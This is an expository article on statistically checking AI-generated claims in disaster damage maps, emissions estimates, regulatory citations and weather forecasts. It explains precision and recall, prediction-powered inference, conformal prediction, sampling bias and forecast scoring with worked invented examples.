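# Verifying AI-generated claims in disaster response, climate policy and regulatory review

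## What is being checked, and against what

Verifying an AI-generated claim means comparing it with something that could show it to be wrong. A claim here is any AI output that can be true or false. It may be a map label that marks a house as destroyed, a forecast of a 30% chance of flooding tomorrow, an estimate of how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a power plant emits each year, or a sentence in a government document that credits a finding to a study. Relief agencies, weather services, climate analysts and regulators work with these outputs, often under deadlines that leave little time to check them.

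Two kinds of AI produce these claims. Prediction models turn measurements or images into a number or a label; they map storm damage, forecast hurricanes and estimate emissions. Language models generate text, and officials use them to draft and summarise documents. The two kinds make different errors. An image model can miss a building whose interior has collapsed beneath an intact roof, because the damage isn't visible in the image, while a language model can cite a journal article that doesn't exist.

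### Three typical outputs

After earthquakes struck the Venezuelan coast in June 2026, Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab mapped the damage around La Guaira with its own software platform. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. An analyst outlines some intact and some damaged buildings on a satellite image taken after the disaster. A small image model trained on those outlines then classifies every pixel in the scene. The software overlays existing building footprints and computes the share of pixels in each footprint that the model classed as damaged. Cloud hid 3,000 of the roughly 72,000 buildings, and the model flagged 8,400 of the rest, or 12%, with each flag making a claim about one building. Responders use maps of this kind to decide where to send help first, although human experts still produce most of them by eye, according to *Revisiting the Task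 of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026).

An emission estimate looks more like bookkeeping. Climate TRACE, a coalition that publishes figures for individual power plants, factories and other sources around the world, approximates each one with two multiplications, which Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues (2025), in *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE*, set out:

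activity = capacity × capacity factor

emissions = activity × emission factor

Capacity is the most a facility could produce, the capacity factor is the fraction it actually produces, and the emission factor is the gas released per unit of output. In some sectors, a machine-learning model estimates the activity figure from satellite images. An imaginary 1,000-megawatt coal plant running at full capacity for a year would generate 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At a capacity factor of 60%, it would generate 5.26 million and, at 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, emit about 4.7 million tonnes. If the plant actually ran at 45%, the true figure would be 3.5 million tonnes, because an error in the capacity factor produces a proportional error in the emissions estimate. Lancellotti and colleagues report an average error of 1.25 million tonnes across 7,163 power plants, whose estimates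 range from zero to 35 million. An error of that size would be about a quarter of the imaginary plant's estimated emissions.

The third output is a sentence with a footnote citing a source. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services invited applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Its notices promoted "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works, and cited public health studies on the subject. In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia observed in August that the studies appeared either not to exist or not to support the text, and called this pattern "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

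### Four kinds of claim

These outputs call for different checks because different things could show them wrong.

Some claims describe a present state that a person can inspect. The simplest example is a flag marking a building as damaged, which is checked most directly by visiting the building. This only works if the building's condition hasn't changed before the inspector arrives. After Cyclone Gezani hit Toamasina, Madagascar, the Microsoft lab mapped damage in the city from images taken on 15 February 2026, then mapped parts of it again from images taken on 29 March. Many buildings labelled damaged in February were labelled undamaged in March. Robinson and colleagues offer repair, cleanup, changed visibility and disagreement between the two model runs as possible reasons, but cannot yet tell them apart. An inspector arriving in April could not have settled whether the February labels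 were correct either. The state must also be definite. Some damage scales include a "possibly damaged" class, which Cioppa and colleagues point out records uncertainty rather than a physical condition, so a site visit cannot refute it. Emission estimates can be inspected in principle, but Lancellotti and colleagues concede that true emissions are rarely observable, so in practice analysts use substitutes.

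A forecast can be checked against what later happens, which is often easy to observe, as when a hurricane comes ashore. But if a model gives a 30% chance of flooding, a single outcome can't show whether that probability was right. Judging the model requires comparing a long run of its forecasts with what happened.

To check a statement about a document, someone has to confirm that the source exists and read it to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Of the four kinds of statement, this is the easiest to check because the source doesn't change in the meantime, though a source that supports the sentence can still be wrong.

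The remaining claims are projections and counterfactuals that a checker cannot compare with an outcome before the decision that depends on them. Examples are the sea level in 2100 and what a country would have emitted last year without its carbon tax, which can never be observed. A checker can still examine the inputs and method behind such a claim, and test the method on past cases.

A sentence can make more than one kind of claim. "A peer-reviewed study found that the rule would prevent 200 deaths a year" contains a claim about a document and a counterfactual claim about the rule's effect. Reading the study settles the first claim without making the estimate of 200 deaths any more certain.

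### Reference data and the ways of counting errors

A checker compares a claim with observations or documents, called reference data, which contain errors of their own. The Microsoft lab, for example, usually tests its maps against labels that people assign by looking at the imagery. Robinson and colleagues therefore warn that, except where field surveys exist, their test scores measure agreement with an expert's reading of the imagery.

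The same caution applies to emissions. *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* compared 65 AI-based estimates for US power plants in 2019 with a separate dataset, Vulcan-power. The average difference was only −1.1% because high and low errors largely cancelled, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely the differences scatter, was 46.4%. One of the researchers behind the comparison, quoted by Northern Arizona University, puts the uncertainty in Vulcan-power at about 15%. That could explain part of the discrepancy at a single plant, but hardly a scatter of that size. An update by Gurney, Aslam and colleagues (2026), *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular and power plant emissions*, found that agreement had improved in some respects and worsened in others.

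Precision is the share of a system's flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. In Black River, Jamaica, after Hurricane Melissa in 2025, Robinson and colleagues estimated a precision of 82% and a recall of 96%. This means that about 18 of every 100 buildings on the damage list did not belong there, and about four of every 100 damaged buildings were missing from it.

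Probabilities and ranges need their own measures. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated model gives a 30% chance of flooding on each of 100 days, floods occur on about 30 of them. A confidence interval is a range from a method that should capture the true value in a stated share of repeated uses, and coverage is the share of intervals that do contain it. If a lab publishes 95% intervals for the damage in 100 towns and only 80 contain the true value, coverage is 80% and the intervals are too narrow.

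Errors are correlated when two sources tend to be wrong on the same cases. Two widely used emission inventories, EDGAR and CEDS, both draw on statistics from the International Energy Agency, so an error in those statistics would appear in both, and their agreement would be weak evidence that either is correct. This matters for climate data because 15 of the 20 global emission datasets that Lancellotti and colleagues reviewed rely on comparison with other datasets as their main test of accuracy.

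### Why accuracy misleads when damage is rare

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, is not among the measures above because it can rank a useless map above a useful one when damage is rare. Suppose a storm destroys 100 of a town's 10,000 buildings. A map that marks no building as destroyed is right about the other 9,900 and scores 99%. A second map that finds 80 of the destroyed buildings but wrongly flags 150 intact ones scores 98.3%.

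| | Blank map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed buildings found, of 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Intact buildings wrongly flagged, of 9,900 | 0 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| Precision | undefined, since it flags nothing | 35% |

The blank map has higher accuracy, but any rescue team would choose the other map because it cuts the search from 10,000 buildings to 230 and still covers four-fifths of the destroyed ones.

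A model's damage map can be blank even where buildings were damaged. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) tested an image model on several disasters, and the model could not detect any damage from an earthquake in Mexico. The damaged buildings were small and scattered through a dense city, and human interpreters could not see them either at 10 metres per pixel.

Precision also falls when damage is rarer, even if the model's behaviour does not change. Robinson and colleagues report that, in an outside evaluation, the Microsoft lab's map of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey caught 43% of damaged health facilities and correctly left 94% of undamaged ones unflagged. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 buildings are damaged, the map makes 43 correct flags and 594 false ones, a precision of about 7%. If 5,000 are damaged, it makes 2,150 correct flags and 300 false ones,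 and precision rises to 88%. A precision figure from one disaster is therefore a poor guide to the next unless damage is about equally common in both. Damage rates often differ widely. The lab's estimates range from 12% of visible buildings in the Venezuelan scene to 62% of the larger buildings in Black River. A map that marked all of those larger buildings as undamaged would have been right about only 38% of them.

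### Cheap claims and expensive checks

For most of the history of science and government, plausible claims took a long time to produce, which filtered out some weak ones. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* that AI has weakened this filter without making claims comparably easier to check. A checker still has to find the evidence, recover the unstated assumptions and see whether the evidence supports them. Everyone who wants to be sure of a claim must reconstruct the structure that its author worked out once.

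Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, describe a verification bottleneck in which AI generates hypotheses faster than experts can evaluate them by hand. Its severity depends on the field. In physics, software can test some hypotheses against established laws, whereas biologists usually have to run an experiment. Mathematics is the exception, since a proof checker such as Lean can verify each step of a formal proof mechanically, as *NOVA* (2026) notes, but no comparable program can verify a report that a roof has collapsed.

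By 2026, the *AI for Science* workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, addressed how researchers should act on AI-generated claims when the truth is "expensive, delayed, incomplete, or unavailable". The workshop is about scientific discovery, but the same difficulties also arise in disaster response, climate policy and regulatory review. Visiting 8,400 flagged buildings is expensive, the outcome of a seasonal forecast isn't known until the season is over, direct measurements of emissions are incomplete, and no one can observe what would have happened without the carbon tax.

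In disaster mapping, AI can produce claims much faster than people can check them. Once an analyst has labelled a few examples, one of the Microsoft platform's two methods scores roughly 100,000 buildings per second on an ordinary laptop's graphics chip. Inspecting just the 8,400 buildings flagged in Venezuela on the ground would take 1,400 hours, assuming ten minutes per building. A similar imbalance is developing in regulation. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Gemini, Google's language model. The department's general counsel told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, whereas writing a complex rule ordinarily takes months or years. One employee understood that the staff's future job would be proofreading. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*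 (2026), other agencies are developing AI tools to sort public comments, and the Treasury has reported one that identifies regulations for repeal.

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) gives some idea of what happens to claims that a limited budget cannot reach. Its audit covered systems that carry out research projects with language models. For one of them, AI-Scientist-v2, the audit could not verify 51 of 122 records within a fixed budget. A language model with web access then searched further. It found support for 28 of the 51, judged that 16 had drifted from their evidence, and left seven unresolved. Unchecked claims are therefore often sound, but nobody could have said which ones were before the second search. That search was also imperfect. When people reviewed 20 selected records from the audit and were free to look for more evidence, they kept only 14 of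 the automated labels.

Ma doubts that better AI would close the gap by itself, partly because careless or dishonest authors can keep using poor tools as long as institutions reward plausible text. Ma also argues that a better generator multiplies one person's output, while a better checker must still work through every item. This second reason seems weaker, since software can check many documents at once. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) also suggests a way to reduce the work for experts. Finding an error requires searching a whole argument, but confirming one that has already been pointed out requires looking at only one spot, so software could do the searching and experts the confirming. That helps with claims a checker can settle by reading or calculating. For claims that need physical tests, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts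 that the cost of testing will stay roughly the same without major investment in scientific infrastructure.

The available checks require very different amounts of work. Inspecting a random sample of buildings gives a confidence interval for the damage across a whole map. Comparing a long run of weather forecasts with what happened tests whether their probabilities are reliable. Independent sensors provide a second measurement of a flood or gas plume, and reports from the public describe streets that no instrument covers. For climate policy estimates, analysts need to check the inputs and the baseline from which reductions are counted. Reading the cited sources exposes invented or misused evidence in regulatory documents. Prompting a model to rate its confidence in a claim, or a second model to check the claim, takes almost no work. The rating is useful only if it is calibrated, and the second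 model's answer is useful only if the two models' errors are not strongly correlated.

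## Confidence intervals built from a checked sample

Most buildings on an AI damage map will never be inspected in person. A few hundred inspections can still support a statement about all of them if inspectors choose the buildings at random. Prediction-powered inference uses such a sample to put a confidence interval around a total or an average, such as the number of damaged buildings in a city. Conformal prediction puts a range around a single prediction, such as the depth of floodwater at one address. Both methods can be used without knowing how the AI model works, but they require checked cases that resemble the unchecked ones, which are often hard to get after a disaster.

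### Correcting a total

Here is an invented example. An image model maps 100,000 buildings after a storm and flags 12% of them as damaged. Inspectors then visit 400 buildings, drawn at random from the whole map, with these results:

| | Damaged | Undamaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Unflagged | 16 | 334 | 350 |
| Total | 56 | 344 | 400 |

The inspectors found damage in 14% of the sampled buildings, while the map had flagged 12.5% of them. The map missed 16 damaged buildings and wrongly flagged 10, so its figure for the sample was 1.5 percentage points too low. Adding 1.5 points to the 12% flagged across the whole map gives a corrected estimate of 13.5%, or 13,500 buildings.

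To see why this works, write Y for the truth about a building (1 if damaged, 0 if not) and f for the map's label (1 if flagged, 0 if not). For every building, Y equals f plus the error, Y − f, so the same holds for the averages:

average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f)

The map covers every building, so the average of f is known exactly. Only the average error is unknown, and a random sample estimates it without bias, however accurate the model is. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named the method and extended it from averages to medians and regression coefficients. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula for averages is identical to one that survey statisticians published in the 1970s.

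The uncertainty comes from the errors in the sample and, in the general formula, from the predictions as well:

variance of the estimate = variance of (Y − f) / n + variance of f / N

Here n is the number of inspected buildings and N is the number on the map. The last term matters when the mapped buildings are a sample from a larger population. Mozer points out that the term vanishes when the map covers every building of interest, as it does in this example. Including it would have added less than 1% to the variance.

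In the sample, 26 buildings have an error of +1 or −1 and the other 374 have an error of zero. The average squared error is 26/400, or 0.065, and subtracting the square of the average error (0.015²) leaves a variance of 0.0648. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.27 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about 11.0% to 16.0%.

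Without the map, the inspectors would have to rely on the 14% damage rate in their own sample of 400 buildings. The variance per building is 0.14 × 0.86, or 0.1204, which gives a 95% interval of 10.6% to 17.4%. Using the map makes the interval about a quarter narrower because the map's errors vary less from building to building than the damage does. Inspectors would need about 740 visits to reach the same precision without it.

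The corrected interval still contains the map's original 12%, so these inspections don't prove that the map undercounts, but they do show how far off it could plausibly be. They also show why the sample has to include buildings that the map did not flag. If the inspectors had visited only flagged buildings, they would have confirmed 80% of them and might have concluded that 9,600 buildings were damaged. The 16 damaged buildings they found among 350 unflagged ones imply about 4,000 more across the city.

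Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on deforestation in the Amazon. They had 1,596 parcels of land with trusted labels for forest loss between 2000 and 2015, gathered largely through field visits, and a model's predictions from satellite images. In each of 100 trials, they treated a random subset as checked and hid the labels of the rest. Using the predictions without correction produced a narrow interval that missed the true fraction. The prediction-powered intervals remained valid and were narrower than intervals from the checked parcels alone. The method needed 21 checked parcels to show that some forest had been lost, compared with 35 when using checked parcels alone. This 40% reduction was for an easy question, since a relief agency or a climate ministry would want to know much more than whether any forest had been lost.

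The same arithmetic can correct a language model's counts. If a model sorts 50,000 public comments into support for a rule and opposition to it, staff can read a random few hundred and use the average error to correct the overall count. But a single correction doesn't fix comparisons between groups. Suppose the model understates opposition by 10 points among individuals, whose sarcasm it misreads, and by 2 points among companies. A correction averaged over everyone adds the same amount to both groups, so the gap between them stays wrong by 8 points no matter how many comments staff read. Mozer, who derives this bias for randomised trials, warns that language models are especially prone to such uneven errors. Staff would need to sample and correct each group separately.

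### How many inspections a map can save

A bad map can make the corrected interval wider than the inspections alone would. This happens when the map's errors vary more than the damage itself. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed the problem with a weight, λ, that controls how far the estimate relies on the map:

estimate = damage rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate on the whole map − flag rate in the sample)

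With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the map. The weight that gives the smallest variance is

λ = covariance of Y and f / [(1 + n/N) × variance of f]

and an analyst can estimate it from the same inspections. In the invented example it comes to about 0.75. The estimate becomes 14% + 0.75 × (12% − 12.5%), or 13.6%, with an interval of 11.3% to 16.0%. For a map with only two labels there is a more intuitive way to reach nearly the same answer. The inspectors confirmed damage in 80% of flagged buildings and found it in 4.6% of unflagged ones. Applying those rates to the map's 12,000 flagged and 88,000 unflagged buildings gives about 13,600.

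Tuning brings a modest gain here because the map was fairly good. It is mainly useful for protecting against a poor map, though the protection is imperfect in small samples, where the weight itself is uncertain. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes a result for normally distributed data in which the tuned method helps only if the correlation between predictions and truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.2 with 27 checked cases.

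An agency planning a survey wants to know how many visits the map will save. In March 2026, Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave a simple answer for averages. The saving is roughly R², the squared correlation between predictions and truth, which is also the share of the variation in the truth that the predictions can account for. An R² of 0.5 halves the number of labels. The full formula also allows for the size of the map:

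n ≥ [σ² − S²N + √((σ² − S²N)² + 4S²Nσ²(1 − R²))] / 2S²

In this formula, σ² is the variance of the truth and S² is the largest acceptable variance for the survey. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, S is that difference divided by 2.8. When the map is much larger than the sample, the formula reduces to n ≈ (1 − R²)σ²/S².

The invented map has an R² of 0.52. Suppose the agency releases extra money if damage exceeds some threshold, and wants an 80% chance of detecting damage that is 3 points above it. The agency would need about 1,050 inspection visits without the map and about 510 with it.

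Chen and colleagues tried the formula on medical data. Predictions of blood pressure with an R² of 0.26 cut the required measurements from 187 to 142, or 24%, close to the rule of thumb. Predictions of cell type with an R² of 0.98 cut the required labels only from 785 to 306, because with just 500 unlabelled cells the average prediction was itself uncertain. The formula also becomes unreliable below about 25 labels, which is a reason for caution about the Amazon study's figure of 21.

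The method saves little work when the outcome is rare. For melanoma, which appeared in 1.8% of the skin images that Chen and colleagues used, an image model reduced the labels needed from 1,334 to 1,296. The same is true of damage maps. If a map has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the Microsoft lab's map of the earthquakes in Turkey, and half of all buildings are damaged, R² is about 0.19 and the map saves nearly a fifth of the inspections. If one building in 100 is damaged, R² falls to about 0.02 and the map saves almost no inspections. Without tuning, the map would then make the interval two and a half times as wide as inspections alone would, because its false flags would far outnumber the damaged buildings.

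### When the checks find no errors

The variance formula fails when the sample contains no errors. If the invented map had agreed with the inspectors on all 400 buildings, the estimated variance would be zero and the interval would shrink to a single point, even though some of the 100,000 labels could still be wrong.

When n random checks find no errors, the rule of three gives a sensible upper limit of about 3/n for the true error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n checks come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 400 clean inspections, the error rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 750 of 100,000 buildings.

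The rule also applies when a language model drafts documents containing 5,000 citations. If staff check a random 100 and find none invented, up to 3% of the total could still be invented, which is 150 citations. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require checking 3,000 citations and finding none invented. These limits assume that staff recognise every invented citation they check. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n.

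### Ranges for single predictions

A driver deciding whether a truck can get through the water on a particular street needs a range around the prediction for that street, which a corrected total doesn't provide. Some models already supply ranges, but these are often too narrow. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) trained a model to output 90% ranges for the number of fungal species in the soil, but only 85.4% of them contained the observed number.

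Conformal prediction uses checked cases to set the width. In its simplest form, split conformal prediction, the procedure for an image model that estimates flood depth would be:

1. Reserve 99 addresses where someone has measured the depth, and keep them out of the model's training.
2. Run the finished model on those addresses and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
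4. For a 90% target, take the 90th smallest.
5. Around each new prediction, draw a range that extends by that amount in both directions.

If the 90th error is 40 centimetres and the model predicts 120 centimetres at a new address, the range is 80 to 160.

*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the rank as (n + 1) times the target, rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or 90. The extra 1 counts the new address. If the reserved addresses and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the statistics, then the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and if it is, it cannot be larger than the 90th reserved error. The range therefore contains the true depth at least 90% of the time. The argument assumes nothing about floods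 or how the model works, but a 90% target requires at least nine reserved cases.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of reserved cases and over new addresses. One set of 99 reserved cases might produce ranges that cover 87% of future addresses, and another set 93%. If the errors are continuous, coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points across such sets.

A uniform margin is also crude, since predictions may be far more uncertain for some places than for others. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, used a more refined method to estimate household wealth from satellite images of about 70,000 African neighbourhoods. Their model first predicts a low and a high value for each neighbourhood, so the range is wide where the images are ambiguous. The conformal step then measures how far these ranges miss on the reserved neighbourhoods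 and adjusts every range by the same amount.

The resulting 90% ranges had a median width of 28.7 points on a wealth index that runs from 0 to 100. Around the average score, a range that wide includes both households with basic floors and few possessions and households with televisions and refrigerators. The model explained 75% of the variation in wealth, which matches the best published results, but most of its ranges were too wide to use for deciding who should receive aid. Conformal prediction doesn't make a model more accurate, and the most useful thing a planner learns from it may be that a range is wide.

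### Coverage on average and in subgroups

A method can reach 90% coverage overall while failing badly in one district. Suppose nine-tenths of addresses are rural, where the ranges contain the truth 94% of the time, and one-tenth are urban, where they do so only 54% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though nearly half the urban ranges are wrong. This can happen because the method sorts all the errors into a single list, where the many easy cases offset the few hard ones.

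Uneven coverage also appears in real data. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) tested a version of conformal prediction designed to cope with regional differences. The task was to predict which of 62 kinds of land use each satellite image showed, using images from 249 countries and regions. For labels, conformal prediction gives a set of candidates instead of a numerical range. With a 90% target, the sets contained the right label 88.6% of the time, and the median set held about seven labels. Coverage was near or above the target in Africa, the Americas and Oceania, but lower in Asia and Europe.

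One remedy is to calculate a separate margin for each group that matters. Pettersson and colleagues did this for neighbourhoods above and below a poverty line, setting a 5% limit on errors in each group. Sorting neighbourhoods by the model's best single estimate wrongly placed 20% of the poor ones above the line and 13% of the others below it. With separate margins, both error rates were 5.0%, but the method left 31% of neighbourhoods unclassified, and these would need a survey. Separate margins require enough checked cases in every group, and the analyst has to name the groups in advance. No finite sample can offer the same assurance for every possible subgroup, because some will contain few or no checked cases.

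### Samples that don't represent the map

After a storm, inspectors go where the roads are open. Suppose all 400 inspected buildings in the invented city were on reachable streets, which hold 70% of the city's buildings. The inspectors found that the map underestimates the share of damaged buildings on these streets by 1.5 percentage points. It underestimates the share by 6.5 points on the blocked streets, where debris makes the image model less accurate. The true average shortfall is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 6.5, or 3 points, so 15% of buildings are damaged, not the 13.5% estimated from the inspected sample.

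The interval of 11.0% to 16.0% contains the true value of 15% only because it is wide. If the inspectors visited 4,000 buildings on the same reachable streets, the interval would narrow to about 12.7% to 14.3% and exclude the true value, so the agency would be more confident in a wrong answer.

Some buildings can have a higher chance of a visit than others, as long as the agency knows those chances. If inspectors visit one in 200 buildings on open streets and one in 500 on blocked ones, the analyst can count each error from an open street 200 times and each error from a blocked street 500 times. Shirota (2026), in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, notes that this weighting removes the bias even when errors cluster in space, as storm damage does. If the chances are unknown, statistical adjustments can leave an error that the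 reported standard error does not reflect. Weighting can't account for buildings that had no chance of a visit, so the agency has to say that its interval doesn't apply to them or find other evidence.

The bias is harder to remove when the damage determines which houses get checked, as when residents of wrecked houses phone for an inspection. Song and colleagues simulated this with house prices by making expensive homes more likely to enter the checked sample. Every method they tried gave biased results, including the ordinary analysis that ignores predictions, and the bias generally grew as the selection became stronger. An analyst can look for warning signs by comparing the sample with the whole map. In the invented example, the map flagged 12.5% of the sample and 12% of the city, a gap well within chance. This comparison can only use features known for every building, so it would not reveal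 that inspectors had missed the houses with hidden damage.

Conformal ranges have a similar problem when staff check easy cases more often than hard ones. Suppose half of all cases are easy, with ranges that miss the truth 5% of the time, and half are hard, with ranges that miss 25% of the time. The real miss rate is 15%. If staff check 30% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones, the miss rate among checked cases is 10%, so the ranges appear to meet a 90% target. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) derives the gap between the real and checked miss rates for ranges that a system updates over time. The gap depends on how strongly the chance of a check is related to the chance of a miss.

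Even a random sample can mislead if the model was trained on it. The buildings that an analyst outlines to train the Microsoft lab's model cannot also serve as the checked sample, because the model will tend to be more accurate on them than on other buildings, making the correction too small. Song and colleagues measured this effect by training a model on 2,000 houses and reusing 1,000 of them as the check. For three of the four quantities they estimated, the 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time. When they kept the check separate from the training data, the intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. Agencies with few labels can divide them into parts and use each part to check a model trained on the others.

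### Checked cases from an earlier disaster

In the first days after a flood, responders may have no local checks and may use the margins from the last flood instead. This creates a distribution shift, meaning that the cases used to establish the guarantee differ from the cases it is now applied to. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that coverage drops when more of the new cases come from a harder group. In the example with rural and urban addresses, a storm that hits equal numbers of each would cut coverage from 90% to 74%, even if the model performed as well as before in both places.

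An analyst can use earlier checks to correct for the shift if only the amount of damage has changed and the map's detection and false-alarm rates have not. The inspectors in the invented city found that the map flagged 71% of damaged buildings and 2.9% of undamaged ones. If the map of the next storm flags 30% of buildings, those rates imply that about 40% are damaged. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this approach to count plankton in images from 2014 using labels from 2013, and their interval contained the true count. But the estimate is sensitive to the assumption that the rates stay the same. If unfamiliar roofs raised the false-alarm rate to 10%, the same 30% would mean that about 33% of buildings were damaged.

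Nisfer, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Sentinel-1 Flood Maps under Event Shift*, tested what happens when a margin moves from one flood to another. Their image model reads satellite radar and gives each pixel a probability of being under water. Conformal risk control, a relative of the method above, chooses the cut-off at which a pixel counts as flooded. A lower cut-off misses less water but marks more dry land. The method picks the highest cut-off that meets this condition on n checked images:

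(n × average share of water missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 10%

For each of ten floods, Nisfer and colleagues set the cut-off using images from other floods. The resulting map missed 17% of the water in Somalia and 20% in Nigeria, although Nigeria contributed only four images. A miss in a single flood doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the average over exchangeable images, but it would matter to people in Somalia. In the other eight floods, the cut-off fell to zero and the map marked every pixel as flooded, an area 4 to 22 times that of the actual water. These maps missed no water but were useless. Nisfer and colleagues caution that the shift between floods can't explain those eight failures, because the cut-off had already reached zero on the images used to set it.

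Pettersson and colleagues recommend budgeting for a small, recent survey wherever a program operates, which would provide new local labels. For flood maps, a small survey may not be enough, because the condition above is very strict in small samples. With 10 local images, the map is allowed to miss an average of only 1% of the water in them, compared with 5.5% for 20 images and 8.2% for 50. Nisfer and colleagues drew repeated random sets of local images and counted how often the new cut-off both met the 10% target and was above zero. This happened in about 1% of attempts with 10 images and, on a different set of floods, in 8% with 20 images. With 50 images it happened in 24 of 30 attempts in Paraguay and never in India or the United States. Many response teams won't have 50 expert-labelled images in the first week, and even the successful maps in Paraguay overlapped poorly with the real water.

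### Labels that record the wrong thing

Both methods treat the checked label as the truth, so neither can detect a label that is wrong or that measures something other than what the user needs. For instance, the labels Nisfer and colleagues used included permanent water, so part of what their maps caught or missed was rivers and lakes, not floodwater.

Building damage labels have a similar problem. The xBD dataset, a standard collection of labelled satellite images from before and after disasters, defines flood damage partly by a building's surroundings. Water around a structure is enough for a label of minor or major damage, according to *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026). A house on a raised foundation could be dry inside and still count as damaged. An interval based on these labels would therefore estimate how many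 buildings had water around them, which may suit a rescue team but not an insurer. Labels for the same building can also differ between satellite and drone images, so a report should state the source of the labels with any interval.

Ground inspection reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the inspectors who produced the 400 reports in the invented city stayed on the pavement, and 12 of the 334 buildings that both they and the map classed as sound had collapsed floors inside. The map's shortfall in the sample would then be 18 buildings instead of 6, and the corrected estimate would be 16.5%, which is outside the interval of 11.0% to 16.0%. Sending a few inspectors indoors would reveal the mistake, but checking more buildings from the pavement would not.

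## Testing probability forecasts of extreme weather

Each day's weather happens only once, so forecasters have to judge a model's probabilities over many forecasts. AI models now often beat traditional ones on everyday weather, but in 2026 researchers published opposite conclusions about whether they also do so on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The researchers had tested different kinds of forecast and counted errors differently. Some rankings also changed depending on which data they used to represent the true weather.

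### Reliability and the Brier score

Weather forecasters often call calibration "reliability". The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) checks the reliability of its outlooks, in which human forecasters estimate the chance that an area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the two-day Atlantic outlooks for 2025 were generally well calibrated, although cyclones formed slightly more often than forecast in the 70–90% range.

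A forecast can be reliable and still useless. Suppose a river floods on 10 days out of 100. A model that gives a 10% chance every day is perfectly reliable, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to put out sandbags. Another model gives a 40% chance on 20 of the days, and the river floods on eight of them. It gives a 2.5% chance on the other 80, and the river floods on two. This model is just as reliable but much more useful, because it separates high-risk days from low-risk ones.

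The Brier score captures the difference. For each forecast it is

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the flood comes and 0.09 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Over the 100 days, the model that always gives 10% averages 0.09 and the more informative model averages 0.0675. Researchers usually report the improvement as a percentage called skill, which here is 1 − 0.0675/0.09, or 25%.

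The square matters. If the true chance of a flood is q and the forecaster states p, the Brier score averages

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. A score is proper if it is best on average when the forecaster states the true probability. The unsquared gap between probability and outcome is not proper. If the true chance is 30%, a forecaster who states 30% would average a gap of 0.42, while one who always states 0% would average 0.30 and score better.

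### Scoring a whole range of temperatures

Emergency planners want to know how hot it will get and whether the temperature will break a record. To estimate both, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its physics-based model many times from slightly different starting conditions, producing a set of runs called an ensemble. If 15 of 50 runs exceed the record, the ensemble gives a 30% chance of a new record. Counting the runs above any other temperature gives the chance of exceeding that temperature.

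The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to all these temperatures at once:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

Here y is the temperature that occurred and F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature would be z or lower. The second term is 1 if y is z or lower, and 0 otherwise. The squared bracket is the Brier score for one temperature z, and the integral adds up these scores over all temperatures. The result is in degrees, and for a forecast of a single value it equals the absolute error.

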